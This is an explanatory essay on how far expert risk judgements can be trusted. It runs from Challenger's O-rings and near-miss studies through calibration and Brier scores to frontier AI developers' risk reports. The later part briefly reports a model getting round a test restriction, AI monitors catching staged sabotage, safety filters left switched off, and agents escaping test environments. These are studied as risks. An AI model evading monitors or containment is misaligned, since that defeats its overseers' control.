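NASA had flown the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a vehicle when it launched *Challenger* in January 1986. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people in the programme how likely they thought a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew.

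Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman points out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the method above, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to establish a rate that low from its record alone. Its 24 flights put the upper limit on the rate at about 12%. If the engineers were right, NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

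The safety officer's figures for solid-fuel rockets came from unmanned flights, and NASA's managers did not accept them. They argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers said that manned programmes relied on engineering judgement rather than numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, their estimates were so far from the engineers'.

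However, the engineers disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's managers again claimed 1 in 100,000. So technical training did not guarantee a sober estimate, and the manufacturer's engineers were more optimistic than those outside the company.

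The warning signs had appeared in the boosters, the two large solid-fuel rockets that helped lift the Shuttle off the ground. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between the sections of each booster. On several flights, hot gas had eroded a ring or blown past it, which the designers had never intended. Each of those flights had returned safely, and officials treated that as evidence that the next would too. Feynman compared this to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from having survived the first shot.

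On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three." Feynman replied that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The damage to the rings varied from flight to flight and nobody fully understood why, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight.

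Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. NASA had originally wanted two samples to run without failure for twice the time it was certifying. After turbine blades began to crack, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds (adjusted for engine power), the time at which the earliest of those cracks had appeared. Later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Some people then argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this kind of gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance".

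The night before the space shuttle Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. The forecast was far colder than for any previous flight. Managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. When the commission that investigated the accident included the flights with undamaged seals, it found damage on all four of the coldest launches but only three of the twenty or so warmer ones.

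NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, when it broke apart on re-entering the atmosphere on 1 February 2003 (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, 2014). A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during the launch. Foam had also come loose on earlier flights, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem.

By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' odds had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' odds, it would have been 39%. Two losses are too few to fix the rate precisely, and are consistent with anything from about 0.2% to 5% per flight. That range includes the engineers' 1 in 100, but the managers' figure is far below it.

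The engineers probably did better partly because they had better feedback. They examined the parts that came back, so they could learn that something was wrong even from a successful flight. A manager who asked only whether the Shuttle had landed saw just 24 successes. Feynman thought that unless the chance of disaster was tiny, flights would produce enough trouble and near failures to estimate it reasonably with standard statistical methods. A NASA paper, *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, likewise warns against counting only passes and failures, because a programme with many narrow escapes can then look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure.

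### Why people learn too little from near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations respond to risk, use "near miss" to mean an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly because of chance. They suspected that managers count near misses as successes, and tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008).

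In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed. The NASA participants made the same mistake as the students.

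In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about earlier near misses, then asked everyone to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Those who knew about the near misses were more likely to take the risk. The researchers concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate could have made the riskier choice reasonable, since each escape is a little evidence that the danger is small.

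One safe outcome should lower an estimate of risk only slightly. If someone is unsure whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 10%, a safe outcome favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 99 to 90. If the near miss also revealed an unknown fault, as with the eroded seals, it could easily be a reason to raise the estimate.

*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports two later experiments on why people feel safer after a harmless near miss. Participants faced an approaching hurricane. Some had learned of an earlier near miss that did no harm, some of one with obvious bad consequences, and some of neither. Those who knew only of the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. Their general willingness to take risks had not changed, but they had become more optimistic, which helped to explain their choices.

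So people's later caution depends heavily on how they interpret an escape. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied reactions to hurricanes and to storms that threatened oil rigs. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, explains that the same event can look "resilient", if people credit their own precautions, or "vulnerable", if they credit luck. People who see it as resilient cut their precautions, while those who see it as vulnerable keep them about the same.

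These experiments used scenarios, and people may behave differently when their own project or safety is at stake. Evidence from real missions also suggests that near misses may go unreported. Peter Madsen, a business professor, analysed anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA flights. BYU News reports that staff were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor, and that reporting improved when the agency emphasised safety more. A short list of near misses may therefore mean either that few occurred or that people did not report them.

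An AI developer can lose this information in the same way. Suppose a model gets round a restriction during a test, and an unrelated software fault stops it before it does any damage. If the team logs the result as "no harm", the release reviewer's record shows no mistake and nobody learns from the event.

### Questions to ask the expert

Asking the expert four questions reveals most of these problems. The answers below are typical of a weather forecaster and of someone who reviews AI models before release.

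| Question | Weather forecaster | Reviewer of AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases like this one have you judged? | Thousands | A few dozen at most, with older models |
| How soon did you learn the result? | By the next day | In days for common faults, but perhaps in years or never for rare harms |
| Who judged whether you were right? | Instruments that record the rainfall | Often colleagues at the same company |
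| Which cases did you never see? | Hardly any | Models that the company blocked, and harm that nobody reported or traced to a model |

The first question is only about cases "like this one". A reviewer with twenty years in software may have judged hundreds of products but only two models that could carry out long tasks without supervision. If the decision is about such a model, those two are the relevant cases.

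It helps to ask when the expert last got a judgement of this kind wrong, how the mistake came to light and what the expert now does differently. An expert who gets regular feedback should have an answer ready. One who can't remember a mistake may be exceptionally good, but is more likely to have heard about only some of the results.

An expert's reputation is a poor way to judge their results. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study experts at work usually rely on peers to identify them. This can work well for fire captains, whose colleagues can see how far a fire spread and compare it with what another captain would have achieved. A release reviewer's colleagues mostly know the same clean record that the reviewer does. A better judge is someone outside the team who uses a definition of failure written down before the release. This stops the team from deciding afterwards that a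 problem no longer counts as a failure, as NASA did with cracks in its turbine blades.

Experts find the question about unseen cases hardest because they can't remember cases they never saw. A listener can help by asking for records of the models the reviewer wanted to block but the company released, the models the reviewer approved but someone else stopped, and every test that ended safely for a reason nobody had planned. If the company keeps no such records, the reviewer has probably never had the feedback needed to tell whether the approvals were right.

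## Comparing the expert's confidence with the expert's accuracy

Some experts have a record of past judgements with known results. A listener can compare how sure these experts were with how often they were right, and use that to interpret their next "90%". This only works if the experts gave numbers, because calling a risk "low" doesn't specify how often such risks should come true.

### Measuring calibration

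Measuring calibration means grouping forecasts by stated probability and counting how often the event happened in each group. Suppose an engineer has made 200 forecasts about whether particular faults would appear in the month after a release.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Faults that appeared | Share that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| 30% | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| 70% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
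| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

This engineer is overconfident. Faults the engineer considered almost certain appeared only 70% of the time, and those considered unlikely appeared more often than the engineer expected. If we plot the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis, the four points form a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve is a straight diagonal line, and the engineer's is flatter. An underconfident forecaster's curve is steeper, because events given a 75% chance might happen 90% of the time.

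Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The scores for Tetlock's forecasts about nuclear weapons measured only discrimination.

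### The Brier score

The Brier score accounts for both the expert's confidence and the expert's accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 90% forecast adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum being averaged if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

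Here are three forecasters who predict rain over the same 100 days, 30 of them wet.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Days with rain | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averager | 30% every day | 30 of 100 | 0.210 |
| Careful | 10% on 60 days, 60% on the other 40 | 6 of the 60, 24 of the 40 | 0.150 |
| Bold | 0% on those 60 days, 90% on the other 40 | 6 of the 60, 24 of the 40 | 0.192 |

The score splits into three parts:

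Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance depends only on how often the event happens, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Discrimination is the squared gap between the rate of rain in each group and the overall rate, averaged over all the days. It is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06 for both the careful and the bold forecaster. Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the rate of rain in each group, averaged in the same way. It is zero for the averager and the careful forecaster. For the bold one it is 0.6 × (0 − 0.1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.042, which offsets most of the 0.06 gained by telling wet days from dry ones.

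The bold forecaster knows as much about the weather as the careful one. A listener with access to the record could recover that knowledge by reading "90%" as 60% and "0%" as 10%. Correcting the averager's forecasts in this way wouldn't help, because there is no further knowledge to recover from them. So a badly calibrated expert can still be worth consulting if someone has kept the record needed to correct the expert's stated probabilities.

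Brier scores are hard to compare across subjects. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that a good score is much easier to get in Phoenix, where the weather varies little, than in St. Louis. In a city where it rains on 5% of days, a person who says "5%" every day scores 0.0475 without knowing any meteorology. An expert's score therefore means little until we compare it with the scores of others who answered the same questions, or with the score from always forecasting the average rate.

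### How many forecasts it takes

An expert who claims to be 90% sure on ten occasions and is right on seven may be overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated expert would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. A good result is just as inconclusive. An expert who claims to be 90% sure but has a true success rate of only 75% would still get eight or more out of ten right about 53% of the time.

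A hundred forecasts are much more informative. A calibrated expert who claims 90% confidence would nearly always get between 84 and 96 right, and would get 75 or fewer right only about once in 75,000 sets of 100. If the expert gets 75 right, we can therefore reject the claim of 90%. But a score of 87 would not show whether the true rate was 90% or a few points lower. With 1,000 forecasts, the usual range narrows to between about 88% and 92%.

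These numbers apply to a single level of confidence, so testing an expert who uses many different probabilities requires a longer record. Claims close to certainty are also harder to test, because even an overconfident expert will seldom be wrong about them. A careless reviewer of releases can easily have a clean record for the same reason.

The forecasts also have to be reasonably independent. If an engineer makes 20 forecasts about one model and they all depend on whether a particular safeguard works, the record is closer to one forecast than to 20. All of the expert's forecasts have to count, and somebody else should tally them, because people tend to remember the predictions they are proud of.

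### Rain, pneumonia and the economy

Weather forecasters' confidence can be compared with their accuracy because they make many forecasts with clear outcomes. Few other professionals could supply such a record. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described American programmes in which forecasters gave their own probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The forecasters were able to give well-calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call reliable. Bickel and Kim (2008) tested longer forecasts too, comparing the stated chance of rain, from the same day to nine days ahead, with whether rain fell.

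Experts can be good at telling likelier cases from less likely ones even when the probabilities they give are poorly calibrated. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) studied physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability that a patient had pneumonia, but they recognised which symptoms were more informative, whether present or absent, and appeared to take proper account of how common the disease was. Their judgement of which patients were more likely to be ill therefore deserved more trust than the probabilities they gave.

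Doctors may give high estimates because missing a case of pneumonia can be much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. That would justify an X-ray at a 5% chance of pneumonia, but not calling the chance 30%. An AI safety specialist who inflates a risk to make sure managers act on it, or a manager who plays one down to avoid a delay, likewise leaves listeners unable to tell the estimate from the recommendation.

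Economists have plenty of data and regular feedback, yet many are badly overconfident. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists predict figures such as growth and inflation and say how uncertain they are. The Irish Times (2024) reported on an analysis of 16,559 of these forecasts, made since 1968. On average the economists were 53% confident but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, found little sign of optimism, according to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024). The economists were too sure of both their cheerful and their gloomy forecasts.

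Psychologists call this overprecision, and it is common outside economics too. They usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are, say, 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy, who reviewed this research, report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. The same test would work for an AI developer's staff if they gave a range for, say, the number of serious bug reports in the first month.

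The economists did better over short periods. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and his colleagues compared the uncertainty that economists stated in the survey from 1982 to 2022 with the size of their eventual errors (Axios, *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look*, 2024). On the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, they report that the two matched on average for forecasts of up to a year, but not for longer ones. Both teams found overconfidence, though the Berkeley figures suggest more of it, partly because the teams used different measures. The New York results suggest that a forecaster's good calibration over six months is weak evidence of good calibration over two years.

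### The Canadian intelligence analysts

Shanteau's review listed intelligence analysts among the professionals who perform poorly despite experience, but the most detailed study of their calibration found something quite different. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts gave their forecasts probabilities from 0 to 10 out of 10. One gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then determined what had happened.

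Of the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score for all the forecasts, where lower is better, was 0.074, whereas forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's 2005 study. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones (0.95 versus 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing), so experience seems to have helped.

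The calibration error came mainly from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes measured an average gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They cut this to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by treating 7.5 out of 10 as 9 and 9 as 10. They worked out the correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones. They also warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

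The researchers had to leave out many forecasts. About 16% had no number, because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of the numbered ones were too vague to have a clear outcome. When the researchers included the vague forecasts with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they instead treated the forecasts without numbers as 50%, it rose to 0.097. Both scores are still good, so the exclusions don't explain the result.

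The choice of questions is a more serious problem. In their reply to the study, Tetlock and Mellers note that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while the forecasters in the 2005 study had done worst on questions that often looked five years ahead or more. The analysts were almost perfectly right on over half of their questions, which suggests that many were easy. Mandel, writing in Policy Options, accepts that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. But he and Barnes found that the analysts were even more underconfident on the harder questions, where people are usually more overconfident. They take this as evidence that easy questions were not the main cause of the underconfidence. Tetlock and Mellers are unconvinced, because the experts rated difficulty after the events, when an outcome can look more predictable than it was. Once a date has passed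 without a fatal clash between Chinese and Japanese forces, for example, a rater might say that was easy to predict, even if one nervous junior officer could have changed the outcome.

The forecasts in the study also reflected more than the analysts' intuition, because managers reviewed each one and the analysts usually consulted colleagues and other officials before a report was finished. We can't tell how accurate the analysts' first impressions were, or whether the reviews improved on them.

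Even so, the results are strong enough to reject the idea that intelligence work teaches analysts nothing. Kahneman and Klein offer a likely explanation for the conflicting evidence. Analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The same analysts could therefore be excellent at forecasting the next six months and poor at forecasting the next ten years. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not routinely track how accurate their forecasts are, so most would not know if their analysts had this weakness.

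### Why confidence misleads

An answer usually comes to mind without the evidence against it. Kahneman and Klein use the example of Julie, a student about to graduate, who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is a weak predictor of grades many years later, so the best guess is much closer to the average student's. People don't notice how weak the evidence is because a clever child becoming a clever student makes a coherent story.

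People can also be confident in a judgement even when something plainly irrelevant has influenced it. They estimate a much higher average price for German cars if an experimenter first asks whether it is more or less than $100,000 than if the experimenter asks about $30,000, because the higher figure makes them think of Mercedes and BMWs rather than Beetles. Kahneman and Klein expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, and note that people are substantially confident in their estimates and deny that the first question affected them. So asking experts whether the first risk estimate they heard has influenced their own would be of little use.

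Fractionated expertise can also cause overconfidence, when experts who are often right about one task become just as sure about another.

Klein thinks the experts he studied may have been less overconfident partly because their work put them in personal danger. A fire commander who overrates his own judgement may be standing on a floor when it collapses. Experts who know their limits also tend to know who understands a problem better than they do. A weather forecaster knows that a colleague elsewhere better understands the local conditions there, and a structural engineer knows when to call someone who works with different materials. A listener can ask an expert who would be better placed to answer the question. An expert who can name someone and explain why has at least thought about the limits of their own knowledge.

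The Canadian results fit Klein's view. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and to sceptical readers in government. The forecasters in Tetlock's study were anonymous and had much less to lose. But Mandel and Barnes did not test this explanation, and facing the consequences of a mistake can distort judgement as well as improve it. Tetlock and Mellers describe how, when politicians blame an agency for missing a threat, its easiest response is to raise the alarm more readily next time, which catches more threats only by producing more false alarms. A delayed release hurts an AI company straight away, while much of the harm from a dangerous one may fall on other people, later. The company's staff have a great deal at stake, but that doesn't make them equally careful to avoid harmful releases and needless delays.

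Feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence. In experiments published in 2005, Sieck and Arkes asked people to judge from five cues whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. The participants could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. They rarely looked at it, were less accurate than it was and were highly overconfident. Telling them the outcomes did not help, nor did ordinary feedback on their calibration. Only a stronger form of calibration feedback made them less overconfident and more willing to use the equation. An organisation that records its experts' forecasts may need to do more than send them the results.

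### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested whether software developers can judge if AI tools make them faster. Developers seem well placed to judge this, since they do the work themselves and know when they have finished. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal probability, and the developers recorded how long it took.

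| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

On these figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. The developers expected 76 minutes and, after months of experience, still believed it had been about 80. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, and even the lower end is far from what the developers believed. Nobody in the trial gave a probability, so it doesn't strictly test calibration. But it does show how little people can learn from doing a job when they never see the alternative. A developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't find out how long it would have taken without it.

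The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in general because the developers knew their projects very well, the projects had high standards for new code, and only 44% of the developers had previously used Cursor, the code editor that most of them used for AI help. The models were mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Becker and colleagues say that their results do not show that AI is unhelpful elsewhere, or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers.

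In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason, and one admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task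 took.

METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the change. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of the effect of current tools. The gap between what developers believed and what the researchers measured is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge their own work. We don't know whether today's developers misjudge it by as much or in the same direction.

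In a later survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much time they saved. The two can differ because people take on different work when AI makes it easy, such as a quick interactive display of their data. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. They may be right, but the survey can't settle the question because it relies on the same kind of self-assessment that turned out to be wrong in the first trial. A manager who wants to know how much time AI saves a team still has to measure some tasks with it and some without, including tasks nobody wants to do by hand.

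## Splitting frontier AI risk into separate judgements

A developer that calls the risk from its AI "low" is combining several judgements, and its staff may be well placed to make only some of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated four risks separately in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. It rated two risks "very low but not negligible": that its own models would commit sabotage, and that individuals or small groups would use them to make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk that better-resourced groups would create new weapons of these kinds "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from AI that automates research "very low".

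Ratings in words can't be checked for calibration, and each of these combines smaller judgements. The sabotage rating, for example, depends on whether a model has harmful goals, whether tests would reveal them and whether monitoring would stop the model from acting on them. Someone could be good at judging the monitoring but not the goals.

The table applies the checks on patterns and feedback to six narrower judgements.

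| Judgement | Are there stable cues? | How fast and clear is the feedback? | How many past cases? | How much trust has intuition earned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the next model will score on existing tests | Yes, until models approach full marks | Weeks or months, and clear | Dozens of models | A fair amount |
| Whether safeguards will survive attack by testers | Some, but attackers adapt | Fast, but clear only when an attack succeeds | Many attempts | A fair amount for finding holes, less for declaring there are none |
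| Whether a model helps novices cause serious harm | Weak, because tests use substitutes for the harm | Slow and partial | A few trials | Little |
| Whether a test environment will contain an AI agent | Good for known faults, poor for unknown ones | Minutes if someone checks, but months in some recent cases | Many runs, few known escapes | Some for known faults, little for unknown ones |
| Whether a model will act against instructions once deployed | Fair for common faults, weak for rare ones | Fast for obvious faults, perhaps never for hidden ones | Huge numbers of conversations, but few models | Some for common faults, little for rare ones |
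| Whether AI will cause a catastrophe | Nobody has shown that there are | None | None | None |

### Test scores and safeguards

Staff who predict a new model's test scores know how earlier models scored and how much more computing power went into the new one. They see the result soon after training, and it is hard to dispute. These are good conditions for learning, though we need to check forecasters' past predictions to see how well they have used them.

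The cues fail when a test becomes too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February, scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one of the company's internal research tests. Anyone can predict that the next model will also score near the maximum, but that score won't show how much more capable it is. Anthropic also estimates how much extra computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. Its best estimate, in which it had low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

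Testers who attack a model's safeguards also learn quickly, because they know at once when they have got the model to do something forbidden. A failed attack shows only that they didn't find a hole in the time they had, so they learn more about how safeguards break than about when a safeguard is secure. The practice is still valuable. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits American and British government testers with materially improving its security.

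Anthropic has also measured one of its safeguards, an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions by the coding agents its staff use. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 staged cases designed to be subtle, and between 98% and 100% in smaller sets, though older and weaker models generated much of the staged material. Employees often approve an agent's commands before it runs them, and Anthropic found this human review weak even against harmful commands with simple disguises. It suspects that reviewers grow careless because almost every command they see is harmless.

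A safeguard has to be switched on as well as effective, and an expert on how well it works may not know where the company has installed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Testers could have attacked those filters every day during that period without discovering the gap, unless they accessed the models the same way the contractors did.

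### Help for novices

To judge whether a model helps novices cause serious harm, staff have to predict what untrained people could do only with its help. Letting people make a weapon to test this would be unethical, so researchers test a safer part of the task.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial at only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

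This produces prompt feedback about plans, but it can't show whether the novices could have carried them out, because a written plan doesn't test practical skills. A laboratory trial comes closer but stops well short of the harm itself. Groups of ten are also too small to reveal much about the rare person with unusual talent or determination, who may matter most.

The judgement also needs more than one kind of expertise. A biologist may know which laboratory steps beginners usually fail but not how much an AI model can help with them. An AI engineer may have the opposite gap. Attacks are so rare that they provide almost no feedback. A year without one would be likely whether a model had doubled the risk or left it unchanged.

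Anthropic has sometimes responded to this uncertainty by assuming the worse case. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help of this kind, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. Staff could make this decision without knowing how dangerous the model was, because they only had to recognise that their tests could no longer show it was safe.

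### Where developers rely on staff judgement

Anthropic's rules now leave more to judgement than they once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, is instead built around regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle.

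Applying the old levels also took judgement, since someone had to decide when a model had reached one. But outsiders could at least ask whether the company had crossed a threshold it had set in advance, whereas now they mostly have to assess an argument. For sabotage, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems won't make a later catastrophe much more likely. In February it judged that its own argument was strong enough.

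The clearest example of reliance on staff is the assessment of whether AI can automate AI research, which could make progress too fast for companies or governments to manage. Anthropic used an internal test in which a score below 0.6 would rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. The threshold rested on the test designer's judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, too high to rule this out. Most of Anthropic's other tests were also near their limits, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

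Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether the model, with better supporting tools, could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. In a smaller survey that Anthropic ran in 2025 for its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, none of seven researchers thought that model could fully automate a junior researcher's work.

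The 16 answers were less reassuring than they sounded. METR, which ran the trials of developers' speed, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with people who had first answered "unlikely", so its corrections could only make the result more reassuring.

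The lowest answer staff could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result, although a 40% chance would hardly support a rating of "very low". Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR suggested neutral wording, more participants and an option for "<1%". It also doubted that staff were calibrated about AI's effect on their work, because developers had badly misjudged their own speed in METR's first trial.

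METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. So the staff may have reached the right conclusion, but their survey did not establish it. METR's review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic didn't remove anything.

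Staff also estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median estimate of 100%, or double. Six months later, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. Both estimates could be right, because a researcher who finishes the coding sooner may still have to wait for an experiment. But colleagues whose estimates differ more than twentyfold are either doing very different work or finding their productivity gains very hard to judge.

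Elsewhere in its case, Anthropic claimed that the tasks used to train Claude were too narrow to encourage it to seek power, and called this claim "researcher-intuition-driven". Its researchers had no precise definition of "narrow", so they asked an earlier Claude model to score each task for this danger from 0 to 100. No task scored above 18. The scores look more objective than the researchers' impression, but nobody has shown that a task scoring 18 is safer than one scoring 40. Anthropic was candid in labelling the claim as intuition, which lets readers give it less weight than a measured result.

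The company probably needs such judgements more than it did before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the next report, notes that Anthropic had become less sure of its low rating for automated research because its best tests had reached their limits.

OpenAI also makes precautionary decisions. It has treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity without firm proof that it had reached that level. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the next level up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that models of Astra's class "may have cyber-critical capabilities" and requires that they be monitored more closely.

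Staff might say they "cannot rule out" a risk whether its probability is 2% or 60%. The phrase is still useful as a rule for action, because uncertainty leads to stronger safeguards instead of an argument about whose intuition is better. But the rule depends on staff noticing when their evidence is insufficient.

### The containment failures of 2026

Developers test AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in closed environments meant to keep them away from other systems. Judging whether such an environment will contain an agent is partly routine. An engineer can check in minutes whether someone has left an internet connection open. It is much harder to judge whether a capable agent will find a flaw that no engineer knows about.

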